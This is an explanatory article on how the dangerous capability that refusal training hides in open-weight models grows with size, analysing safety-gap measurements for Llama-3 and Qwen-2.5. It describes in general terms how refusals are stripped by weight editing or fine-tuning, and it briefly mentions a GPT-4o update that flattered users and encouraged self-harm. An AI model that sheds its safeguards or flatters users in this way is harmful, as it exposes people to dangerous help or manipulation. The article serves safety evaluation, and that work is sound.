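# How the dangerous capability hidden beneath refusal grows with model scale

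## What does a model's refusal hide, and why does open release expose it?

Most developers train large language models, which are programs that write text in reply to text, to refuse requests for dangerous help, such as with a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network. Refusal is a habit added on top of what the model learned earlier, and anyone who has a copy of the model can train that habit away. Doing so exposes the model's latent capability, the dangerous help that its earlier learning makes possible. Researchers have begun to measure how this capability changes as models get larger, because a developer who tests only the refusing version may badly misjudge what a release makes available.

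### Parameters, pretraining and refusal training

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how companies should release open models, describes them as storing what the model has learned. When a user types a question, a program turns the words into numbers and combines these with the parameters in a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

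A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, with "B" for billion. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) compared models from 0.5B to 405B parameters, a roughly 800-fold range. The top of that range is still a realistic size for a current model, since GLM-5.3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320B parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

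The parameters start out random and get most of their content in pretraining. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the correct fragment more probable. This is repeated over trillions of fragments. Nobody chooses which facts the model learns. Knowing how yeast behaves improves its predictions of texts about baking, so it tends to learn this, and it learns about toxicology and network protocols in the same way. Larger models have more room for such regularities and, other things being equal, answer more factual questions correctly. A model "knows" something only in the sense that its parameters make accurate statements on the subject probable.

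A pretrained model continues text, which makes it a poor assistant. Developers train it further on far less material, showing it examples of good answers and rewarding the kinds of answers people rate highly. Refusal training happens during this later stage. Developers collect dangerous requests and adjust the model's parameters until a polite refusal is the most probable reply.

### Cannot and will not

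Suppose a bank builds a customer assistant on a large general-purpose model and trains it to decline every question unrelated to banking. When a customer asks for a sourdough recipe, the assistant declines. So does a very small model that the bank has trained the same way. To the customer, the two models look the same. A model's expressed capability is the help it gives, as released, when someone asks for it, and neither of these models has any in baking.

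Now the bank trains the refusals away. The large model produces a good recipe, since its pretraining text contained thousands of them. The small one produces a recipe with ten times too much salt. The models differed from the beginning in latent capability, which is the help that the same weights can give once refusal is gone, but the bank could not have discovered this by counting refusals.

The same holds where the subject is a pathogen or a software exploit. Ordinary users of the published model get its expressed capability, while a person who modifies the model gets its latent capability. Dombrowski and colleagues, of the research organisation FAR.AI, use the term "safety gap" for the difference in how much dangerous help the published and modified versions give. They use it to judge whether a safeguard has reduced a danger or only suppressed it.

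Refusal training probably suppresses dangerous knowledge rather than removing it, because it rewards a certain kind of reply. Once a model is likely to refuse a dangerous request, nothing in the training further changes the parameters that encode the underlying chemistry. The developer would not want it to, because the model uses the same parameters to help students and pharmacists. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. Refusal, by contrast, seems to depend on little of a model's internal machinery. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of this machinery could determine whether a model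 refused a request.

The cost of removing refusal supports the same view. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a paper on how much access the public should have to advanced models, describes an early experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. That is too little to teach a model of that size the chemistry or programming it knows, so the knowledge must have been in the weights already.

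Removal can also happen by accident. Developers routinely fine-tune models, training them a little further on their own material to suit a particular job. Qi and colleagues found that this can weaken refusal even when the material is harmless. A firm might adapt a model to its product catalogue and unintentionally make it refuse less. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that the firm may then publish the adapted version or offer it as an online service, where people with worse intentions can find it.

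When harmless training material accidentally weakens refusal, any accurate dangerous answer the model gives afterwards must draw on something it learned before, because the new material contains no dangerous instructions. But weakened refusal shows only that a model will answer. A small model may answer every dangerous question and get most of them wrong, so willingness and knowledge need to be measured separately. Developers can also try to keep dangerous material out of pretraining, which, unlike refusal, would leave the model with less to reveal once its safeguards are stripped away.

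### Hosted models and open weights

How much latent capability matters depends on who can get at the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum of release. At one end, a company keeps a model to itself. Further along, it lets people use the model through an app, lets their software send requests to it, or offers a fine-tuning service that it supervises. In all these cases the weights stay on computers that the company controls, and the model is called "hosted" or "closed". An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Many people call such models open source, but Bengio and colleagues reserve that term for releases that include the training code and data under a permissive licence.

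The provider of a hosted model can guard against misuse in several ways besides refusal. It can screen inputs and outputs, as Anthropic does with its hosted model Fable 5. IT Brief New Zealand reports that separate classifiers try to detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses of Fable 5 while allowing ordinary defensive work. A provider can also monitor for misuse and act on it. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes malicious uses of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, each of which Anthropic says it disrupted. Finally, a provider can choose its users. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, which can build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help, only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities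 in important software.

Finally, a provider can withdraw a hosted model. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights later that year and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI had no comparable way to reverse that release. A website can delete its copy of a model, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real obstacle for casual users, but copies on private machines remain, and a corrected version helps only the people who choose to install it.

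Screening is no more reliable, because users can leave off a filter that the developer publishes alongside the weights. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows the limits of a careful developer's control. The company held the weights back for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, and it built in several layers of protection, including systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026 that, according to critics, such layers become harder to enforce once others can download and alter the model.

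Hosting a model gives only partial protection. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* also cites an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through the provider's fine-tuning service. Thieves might also steal closed weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. Still, a provider that discovers a vulnerability in a hosted model can fix it. After an open release, only the safeguards inside the weights reliably stay with the model, and for most models that means refusal training. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that anyone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. The practical limit for a determined user of an open-weight model is therefore the model's latent capability.

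### How common stripped models are

Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or the motive to remove a model's safeguards. These users may not need the skill, because other people have already published models with the safeguards removed. Stokel-Walker reported in the publication *Transformer* in November 2026 that in July, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards.

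That figure counts uploads, many of which may be variants of the same few originals. The tags are the uploaders' own descriptions. One uploader says that a stripped version of GLM-5.3 still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, and others may have removed less of the refusal or damaged the model in the process. The count also misses stripped models that are untagged or kept private, and it doesn't measure how many people use these models or for what. It does show that stripped models are a routine product of open release, so they are worth testing.

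Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems or gain unauthorised access. In early October it took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for offensive cyber operations, but similar models remained, and the company did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it treated them differently. Specialists are divided. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip a model themselves but sees a further risk in distributing the result to everyone. The developer of one removal tool objects that a model without refusals merely answers questions, and that this is no evidence of the user's intentions. Arditi admitted to feeling "a bit torn".

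### What open weights are good for

The case for open release is strong, and much of it rests on the same freedom to modify that makes stripping possible. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, more than almost any university and most countries can afford. Open weights let people on modest budgets adapt an existing model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical note-taking. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patient data elsewhere. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that users get a dependable base that no provider can alter or discontinue. They may also pay much less. One long run on AISI's simulated corporate network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, although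 DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

Open release also benefits safety research. Some experiments, including some of AISI's, require direct access to the weights, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety studies of a model close to the frontier.

Refusal can also turn away people with good reasons to ask. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model for its defence after a commercial frontier model had refused. Z.ai argues more broadly that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools without depending on a few closed companies. Fasano and colleagues, whose employer Anthropic competes with Z.ai, criticise GLM-5.3's safeguards as lax but grant that its capabilities can help defenders. In 2024 the US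 National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and to act as they improved.

### What developers test

That recommendation assumes that someone measures what a model can do without its safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what leading open-weight developers had disclosed by mid-2025 and found no sign that they tested their models with the safeguards removed. Meta said that it had assessed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but published neither methods nor results. Alibaba's report on its Qwen-2.5 models included a brief evaluation, which showed low compliance with requests about topics such as crime and fraud. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1. Practice has since changed somewhat. Before releasing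 its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained versions of them to perform well on harmful tasks and reported that they stayed below its threshold for high capability.

Testing only the released model may understate the danger by more as models grow, in which case a developer could not allow for the error by assuming it is about the same for every model. Pretraining gives larger models more knowledge, including dangerous knowledge. If refusal training works equally well at every size, the released versions of a 1B model and a 400B model will look equally harmless, even though the larger one could give far more dangerous help without its refusal training. If larger models refuse more consistently, the larger one will even look safer. Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap between what models revealed with and without refusal widened with size in the two families they examined, Meta's Llama-3 and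 Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. However, both families date from 2024, and the measure was rough. How far anyone can rely on the ordinary safety test of an open-weight model depends on whether the pattern holds more generally.

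## How is the hidden capability measured?

Dombrowski and colleagues measure a model's knowledge and its willingness to help separately, using two sets of questions that they consider safe to publish, and multiply the results. A more direct test would put realistic dangerous requests to the released model and to a version with its refusals removed, and experts would compare both sets of replies with correct answers. The researchers knew of no such test when they built their toolkit. The answer sheet for one would amount to a set of instructions, and they warn that publishing such a test could create serious security risks.

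### Knowledge

They measure knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test that Dombrowski had earlier helped create. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), academics and technical consultants wrote its 3,668 questions at a cost of more than $200,000. The test has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, each with four possible answers. The writers first worked out how a language model might help someone prepare an attack, then asked about things that person would need to know. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

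A public test of dangerous knowledge could teach that knowledge, so the writers asked only about facts that a person would have to learn first, neighbouring topics, or single components of a larger task. The team removed questions that experts flagged as too sensitive. In biology and chemistry, two further experts reviewed each question to check for sensitive material.

The test measures some reasoning as well as knowledge. The biology questions are mostly about published research and laboratory methods. More than 60% of the cybersecurity questions are about finding weaknesses in software and building attacks on them, and many of these require the model to interpret code or a record of network traffic.

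Li and colleagues argued that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed to make a weapon. They also checked whether the public questions could stand in for more dangerous ones, using 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive. They tested Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, before and after a procedure meant to erase its hazardous knowledge. Both times it scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones. This supports using WMDP as a proxy, but the check covered only one small model, and the private questions were also multiple choice, so they don't measure whether the model could write out a useful answer.

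Refusal could still spoil the measurement, because a model that declined to answer would score as if it lacked the knowledge. WMDP questions are mostly harmless and models rarely refuse them, but Dombrowski and colleagues also use a scoring method that doesn't depend on the model's written reply. The toolkit compares the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D as the start of its reply, and records the most probable letter. Suppose a model gives 90% to the first word of a refusal, 6% to C and 1% to each of the other letters. It would very likely refuse if it had to write a reply, but the toolkit records C. The resulting accuracy therefore reflects what the model has learned even when refusal would hide it, and the evaluators found that stripping refusal from a model usually changed this accuracy very little.

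### Willingness

The compliance rate is the share of dangerous requests that a model answers instead of refusing. WMDP is unsuitable for measuring it because its questions give a model little reason to refuse, and existing collections of harmful requests deal mostly with ordinary crime. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore had a language model list topics related to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and write open-ended requests about each. They then discarded the requests that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labelled safe. This left 283 biological, 312 chemical and 516 cyber requests, which they published without answers.

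The model under test writes a free-form reply to each request. StrongREJECT, a grading system that also uses a language model, then judges whether the reply complied or refused. The evaluators chose it because its judgements agree well with human judgements of harmfulness. Grading is fairly easy here because most refusals are obvious. The requests are a weaker part of the measurement, because machines wrote and filtered them and they may not resemble what a capable attacker would ask.

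An earlier version of the method used WMDP to measure both knowledge and willingness. According to FAR.AI's summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, the researchers reworded the chemistry questions that Llama Guard had flagged as dangerous into open-ended requests. Both measurements then covered the same material, but that material had already been screened to keep out anything sensitive. The newer requests are more plainly dangerous and so test refusal training more realistically, but they no longer match the questions that measure knowledge.

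### The safety gap as a formula

With *a* for accuracy on WMDP and *c* for the compliance rate, the model's effective dangerous capability *E* is:

E = a × c

A model that answers 80% of the WMDP questions correctly and complies with half of the dangerous requests scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The safety gap *G* is the stripped model's score minus the released model's:

G = a(stripped) × c(stripped) − a(released) × c(released)

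Meta's Llama-3.3-70B shows how this works for biology. As released, it had an accuracy of 0.82 and complied with 18% of the requests, so its effective dangerous capability was 0.15. The most compliant stripped version had the same accuracy and complied with 99%, which gives 0.81. The gap is 0.66. When stripping leaves accuracy unchanged, as it did here, the formula simplifies:

G = a × [c(stripped) − c(released)]

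The gap can therefore widen because a model knows more, because stripping makes it more compliant, or because the released version refuses more reliably. The last of these doesn't make the stripped model more dangerous. Llama-3.1-70B, an earlier model of the same size, had almost the same accuracy and complied with every biological request once stripped, but its released version already complied with 39%, so its gap was only 0.50. The newer model's gap is a third larger, although the two stripped models score almost the same, at 0.82 and 0.81. A developer could shrink the gap to zero by releasing a model with no refusal training. The stripped model's own score is a better first guide to what a release makes available.

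That score depends partly on how well the evaluators stripped the model of its refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues made four stripped versions of Llama-3.3-70B, whose compliance with biological requests ranged from 66% to 99%. The model's gap ranges from 0.39 to 0.66 depending on the version. A determined user would keep the version that worked best, so the highest figure is the relevant one, and even that may fall short of what a more skilled person could achieve. Comparing a small model with a large one is also fair only if the evaluators stripped both equally well.

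### Correcting for guesses

A model that knows nothing about biology will still get about a quarter of four-choice questions right. If it also complies with every request, the formula gives it an effective dangerous capability of 0.25, when in fact it has none. The usual correction assumes that a model knows the answer to some share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest:

a = k + 0.25 × (1 − k), so k = (a − 0.25) / 0.75

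In biology, the smallest Llama-3 model that Dombrowski and colleagues tested had an accuracy of 0.57, which becomes 0.43 after correction. The largest had 0.85, which becomes 0.80. The larger model's score is therefore about one and a half times the smaller one's before correction and nearly twice as high after it. Because the toolkit uses raw scores, it overstates every model's knowledge, especially that of the weakest models.

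Even the corrected figures are probably too high, because a model that doesn't know the answer can still do better than random guessing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) put the figure at 42% and found that options such as "all of the above" are correct most of the time. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three language models the four options without the question, the models chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time. All three were right on the same 405 questions, compared with about 20 expected from random guessing. The best of the three probably hadn't memorised the answers, since its training text reportedly ended before WMDP came out, though a model trained later could well have seen the test.

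O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions, which left 868. A 6.9B model they had trained scored 53% on the full biology test but 43% on the reduced one. With the standard correction for guessing, its estimated knowledge falls by about a third, from 37% to 24%.

The reduced test may overcorrect, as some of the 405 discarded questions could have been testing real biology. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, shows why a model that answers correctly without seeing the question isn't always using a trick. Given a list containing styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might pick the can because it is the only drink. It might also work out that the missing question was probably about recycling, which takes some knowledge of the subject.

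These shortcuts could make the gap between small and large models look smaller or larger than it is, and it is hard to tell which. If every model could reach 50% from clues in the options, the scores of 0.57 and 0.85 would correspond to 0.14 and 0.70, and the small model would have very little of the knowledge being tested. But if larger models are better at using the clues, part of their advantage comes from that skill, and the true difference in knowledge is smaller than it looks. Small models do use some of the clues. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* examined 172 biology questions that Google's Gemma 2B answered correctly however the options were ordered. For 39 of them, the model chose the right answer in every order even without seeing the question.

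One remedy is to leave the answer options out of the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they adapted 1,076 of the biology questions. They then compare the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjusted for length. This version is harder because the model can't compare the options with one another. A measurement of the safety gap could use it without changing the rest of the formula.

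### Multiplying answers to different questions

Ideally, effective dangerous capability would be the share of dangerous requests that a model answers correctly. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives that share only if the model is as accurate on dangerous requests as it is on WMDP, and as accurate on the requests it answers as it would have been on those it refuses.

Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the first condition may fail. If models are worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones in WMDP, the product is too high. That seems likely, since recognising the right answer among four is easier than writing a method that works. The size of the error is unknown and may differ between a 1B model and a 405B one.

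The second condition could fail if, for example, a released model refused detailed requests but answered vague ones that need only textbook facts. If WMDP accuracy did carry over to dangerous requests, the resulting error would be limited, because the share of requests that a model both answers and gets right can't exceed the smaller of *a* and *c* or fall below *a* + *c* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). For the most compliant stripped version of Llama-3.3-70B, with an accuracy of 0.82 and a compliance rate of 0.99, the share must lie between 0.81 and 0.82. For the released version, it could be anything from 0 to 0.18. The gap would then be between 0.63 and 0.82, compared with the toolkit's estimate of 0.66. So for a thoroughly stripped model, a failure of this condition could overstate the gap only slightly. The error could be larger for a partly stripped model. With a compliance rate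 of 0.66 and an accuracy of 0.81, for example, the share could be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.66.

### Compliance and correctness

The published requests have no reference answers, so the toolkit never checks whether a stripped model's replies are true. StrongREJECT can't make up for the missing check. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* describes a case in which StrongREJECT had limited ability to judge an answer's accuracy and gave a high harmfulness score to a reply that could have led to "a roundabout form of harm" at most. The evaluators rely on WMDP to account for errors, but WMDP is multiple-choice, so it doesn't test whether a model can write the coherent explanation that a person seeking help would need.

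Stripping can damage a model's ability to explain things without affecting its multiple-choice answers. Dombrowski and colleagues had another language model rate answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. In one stripped version of Llama-3.2-1B, the average rating fell from 0.80 to 0.58, while accuracy on the WMDP biology questions stayed at 0.57. A second stripped version of the same model kept its answer quality, so a careful user could avoid the damage. But the formula has no term for answer quality, so it probably overstates how much help a clumsily stripped model could give.

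The opposite error is also possible. If the grader counts a muddled or empty reply as a failure to comply, a weak model loses points for incompetence twice, once in its compliance rate and again in its accuracy. That would make small models look less dangerous relative to large ones than they are, and exaggerate how much the gap grows with size.

### The top of the scale

In biology, the best models were already close to the maximum score when the toolkit appeared. Li and colleagues recorded 82% accuracy for GPT-4 in 2024, and the largest Llama-3 model reached 85%. A later model could score at most 15 percentage points higher than that, even if it could also plan an experiment and correct a user's mistakes along the way. If the biology curve flattens among the largest models, the cause may be a lack of harder questions in the test. The cybersecurity questions left more room for improvement,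 since GPT-4 answered only 55% of them correctly.

Equal steps on the scale need not represent equal increases in danger either. A rise from 0.4 to 0.5 might come from textbook facts that anyone could look up, and a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 from specialised knowledge that few people have. The margins of error that Dombrowski and colleagues publish cover only the uncertainty from using a limited number of questions, which is about 0.05 either way for an accuracy of 0.65 on the 408 chemistry questions. They do not cover the possibility that a model could do well on all the questions and still be of little use to an attacker.

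## How does the gap change with size in the Llama and Qwen models?

In both families that Dombrowski and colleagues tested, the safety gap is much wider for the largest models than for the smallest, but it doesn't widen with every increase in size. Part of the growth comes from greater knowledge, and the rest comes from differences in how often models comply, both before and after stripping.

The researchers tested six of Meta's Llama-3 models, from 1B to 405B parameters, and five of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B. Method A removes refusal by editing a model's weights directly, and method B removes it by fine-tuning the model. The table shows each model's effective dangerous capability in biology, which is its WMDP accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate. The accuracies and compliance rates are the published figures. The products, the gaps and the breakdowns of growth below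 are calculated from those rounded figures, so some sums are off by 0.01.

| Model | Released | Stripped, method A | Stripped, method B | Gap, A | Gap, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.57 × 0.02 = 0.01 | 0.56 × 0.67 = 0.38 | 0.57 × 0.58 = 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.66 × 0.03 = 0.02 | 0.66 × 0.85 = 0.56 | 0.67 × 0.70 = 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 × 0.00 = 0.00 | 0.74 × 0.98 = 0.73 | 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
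| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.83 × 0.39 = 0.32 | 0.82 × 1.00 = 0.82 | 0.82 × 0.81 = 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.15 | 0.82 × 0.99 = 0.81 | 0.82 × 0.78 = 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.85 × 0.03 = 0.03 | – | 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 | – | 0.65 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.51 × 0.74 = 0.38 | – | 0.45 × 0.51 = 0.23 | – | −0.15 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.67 × 0.75 = 0.50 | 0.65 × 0.92 = 0.60 | 0.67 × 0.79 = 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
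| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.75 × 0.43 = 0.32 | 0.74 × 0.99 = 0.73 | 0.75 × 0.98 = 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.81 × 0.20 = 0.16 | 0.81 × 1.00 = 0.81 | 0.82 × 0.95 = 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.84 × 0.21 = 0.18 | 0.84 × 0.98 = 0.82 | 0.84 × 0.92 = 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The dashes mark two models for which method A produced no usable version.

### Knowledge in the Llama models

The accuracy of the released Llama models rises from 0.57 at 1B to 0.85 at 405B, and removing refusal barely changes it. Method A never changed a Llama or Qwen model's accuracy by more than 0.02 in any subject. Neither did method B, except on the smallest Qwen model, which lost 0.06 in biology and 0.05 in chemistry. Nearly all of the difference between a released model and its stripped version therefore comes from compliance.

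The gains in biology get smaller as the models grow. Accuracy rises by 16 points from 1B to 8B, by 9 from 8B to Llama-3.3-70B, and by only 3 from there to 405B. The last gain is about the smallest the test can detect. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, gives 95% margins of about 2 points either way for biology scores in this range.

Actual knowledge may grow more than these scores suggest, because weak models seem to benefit more from clues in the answer options. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) tested a model that got 85% of the WMDP biology questions right, the same as Llama-3.1-405B. It still got 80% on a reworded "robust" set of 811 questions. After correction for guessing, its score fell from 0.80 to 0.74, or about 8%. The 6.9B model that O'Brien and colleagues tested lost about a third of its corrected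 score on their reduced set. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two question sets differ and it includes just one strong model and one weak one.

### The dip at 70B

The stripped Llama models score higher at every increase in size, whichever method the researchers used, but the gap doesn't always grow. By method A it rises from 0.36 at 1B to 0.54 at 3B and 0.73 at 8B, then falls to 0.66 for Llama-3.3-70B, even though that model scores 0.09 more than the 8B model once stripped. The gap falls because the formula subtracts 0.15 for the released Llama-3.3-70B but nothing for the released 8B model, which complied with almost none of the biological requests. By method B the gap also falls, from 0.53 at 8B to 0.49 at 70B, then rises to 0.65 at 405B, where the released model again refused almost everything.

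A dip of 0.06 is only slightly larger than the margin of error from the limited number of questions and requests, which is about 0.05 by a rough calculation. If Llama-3.1-70B replaces Llama-3.3-70B, the gap measured by method A falls from 0.73 to 0.50, far too much to be chance. Dombrowski and colleagues left Llama-3.1-70B out of their paper's charts because its results overlapped with those of Llama-3.3-70B, but the results overlap only for the stripped versions, not the released ones. They used Llama-3.1-70B instead in the charts of FAR.AI's summary. The trend could therefore look rather different to a reader depending on which 70B model a chart includes.

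The researchers note that earlier work also found Llama-3.3-70B unusually compliant, but they don't explain why. Differences in Meta's safety training between models may be the reason. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the family, smaller models needed a larger proportion of safety examples in their training, and it was harder to make them refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones, so Meta used different mixtures of safety examples for different sizes. A released Llama model's compliance therefore reflects its safety training as well as its size.

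How the gap changes with size also depends on the requests. When Meta tested whether its models would run malicious code, the 405B model complied 10.4% of the time and the 70B model 3.8%, the reverse of their order in the biology results. Llama-3.1-8B behaved more consistently across tests. It refused nearly everything in the case study, and in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, it complied with 8% of requests, the lowest rate of any model tested.

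### Small Llama models that keep refusing

Much of the growth in the Llama gap from 1B to 8B comes from method A removing refusal more completely from the larger models. After method A, the 1B model still refused a third of the biological requests, the 3B model 15%, and the 8B model only 2%. The larger models' advantage in this range therefore reflects both better knowledge and more complete removal of refusal.

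We can separate the two causes by multiplying the change in each factor by the average of the other. From 1B to 8B, accuracy after method A rises by 0.18 and average compliance is 0.825, so knowledge contributes 0.18 × 0.825 = 0.15. Compliance rises by 0.31 and average accuracy is 0.65, so compliance contributes 0.31 × 0.65 = 0.20. Together they account for the stripped model's rise of 0.35, more than half of which comes from compliance.

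If every stripped model complied with every request, its effective dangerous capability would equal its accuracy. The stripped score would then rise by 0.26 from the 1B model to Llama-3.3-70B. That is still substantial, but about two fifths less than the 0.44 rise for the researchers' versions.

Which figure is more realistic depends on why the small models comply less. The 1B Llama model probably still had some of its refusal training intact, rather than being unable to write replies that the grader counts as help. Method A left its answers to harmless trivia questions as good as before, and it brought Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a model of similar size, to 92% compliance under the same grader. If so, a better removal method would raise the 1B model's score, which it wouldn't do if the model lacked the ability. The published figures would then understate what the small models can do and overstate how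 fast the danger grows with size.

Above 8B this problem largely disappears for method A, because compliance is already close to 100%. The stripped model's further rise of 0.09 from 8B to Llama-3.3-70B comes almost entirely from greater knowledge.

### The missing result at 405B

The researchers have only method B for the largest Llama model, 405B, and method B was the weaker of the two on every other Llama model. The 405B model was too large for the toolkit to strip refusal from it on their hardware. They fine-tuned a compressed copy separately, but couldn't make a good version with method A.

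The best available stripped version of Llama therefore scores about 0.81 at 70B and 0.68 at 405B, but the score falls only because method A is missing at 405B. With method B alone, it rises from 0.64 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.68 for the 405B model. Even with complete compliance, the 405B model's accuracy would limit its score to 0.85, for a gap of 0.82. The gap for a thoroughly stripped version therefore lies somewhere between 0.65 and 0.82, and the upper part of that range is more likely if method A would have worked as well as it did at 8B and 70B.

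Under method B, the stripped score rises by 0.35 across the full range from 1B to 405B, with about 0.19 of the rise coming from knowledge and 0.16 from compliance. The released models' scores differ by only 0.01 between the smallest and largest models, so almost all of the growth in this version of the gap comes from the rise in the stripped score.

### Qwen: larger models that refuse more

The Qwen results allow a cleaner comparison of sizes. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes seven open-weight sizes released as one generation, pretrained on a dataset of 18 trillion word fragments and later trained with rewards for harmlessness, among other qualities. Dombrowski and colleagues tested five of the seven, leaving out 3B and 14B.

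By method A, the gap grows from 0.10 at 1.5B to 0.41 at 7B and 0.65 at 32B, and stays at 0.65 at 72B. Growth of 0.55 looks even more dramatic than in the Llama models, but most of it has a different cause:

| Qwen-2.5, biology, method A | 1.5B | 72B | Contribution to the gap's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped model's score | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Released model's score | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
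| Safety gap | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

About two fifths of the gap's growth comes from the stripped model becoming more capable, and the other three fifths comes from the released model scoring lower as size increases. The released 1.5B model complied with 75% of the biological requests, so stripping it could reveal little more capability. The released 72B model complied with 21%.

Knowledge plays an even smaller part than this division suggests. Of the stripped model's 0.23 increase, about 0.18 comes from higher accuracy and 0.04 from higher compliance. In the released model, better refusal alone would have lowered the score by about 0.41, but the larger model's greater knowledge raised it by about 0.08 because each request it answered added more to the score. If the released 72B model had complied as often as the 1.5B one, its gap would have been only 0.19, with the same latent capability.

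Method B gives similar results from 1.5B upwards, with a gap that grows from 0.03 to 0.60. At 0.5B, Method A failed altogether and Method B gave a gap of −0.15. The released model already complied with 74% of the biological requests, and fine-tuning made it less compliant and less accurate. The gap is negative because trying to remove the model's refusals damaged it, not because refusal training had made it more dangerous. A user looking for dangerous help could always keep the released version, so the sensible minimum for the gap is zero.

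### Do released models look equally safe at every size?

Four of the six released Llama models score between 0.00 and 0.03 for effective dangerous capability, and the two 70B models are the exceptions. The four scores are flat because refusal was already close to complete at 1B. The released 1B model refused 98% of the biological requests, which left almost no room for improvement, and the 405B model refused 97%. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the effective dangerous capability of the released models is "roughly constant with scale" because refusal improves along with knowledge, but that explanation doesn't fit these four models.

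In the Qwen models, refusal does improve with size. The released models' score falls from 0.50 at 1.5B to 0.32 at 7B and then to 0.16 and 0.18 at the larger sizes, so the larger models look safer than the smaller ones. But the stripped models' scores rise at every step by method A. An evaluator who tested only the released models would therefore see hardly any sign of the underlying growth in the Llama family and would see an apparent decline in the Qwen family.

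The Llama results are better evidence than the Qwen results that latent capability can grow while the released models show almost none of it. More of the growth in the Qwen gap comes from refusal in the released models. The two families look more alike on stripped scores, which reach 0.81 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.82 for Qwen-2.5-72B by method A.

### Chemistry and cybersecurity

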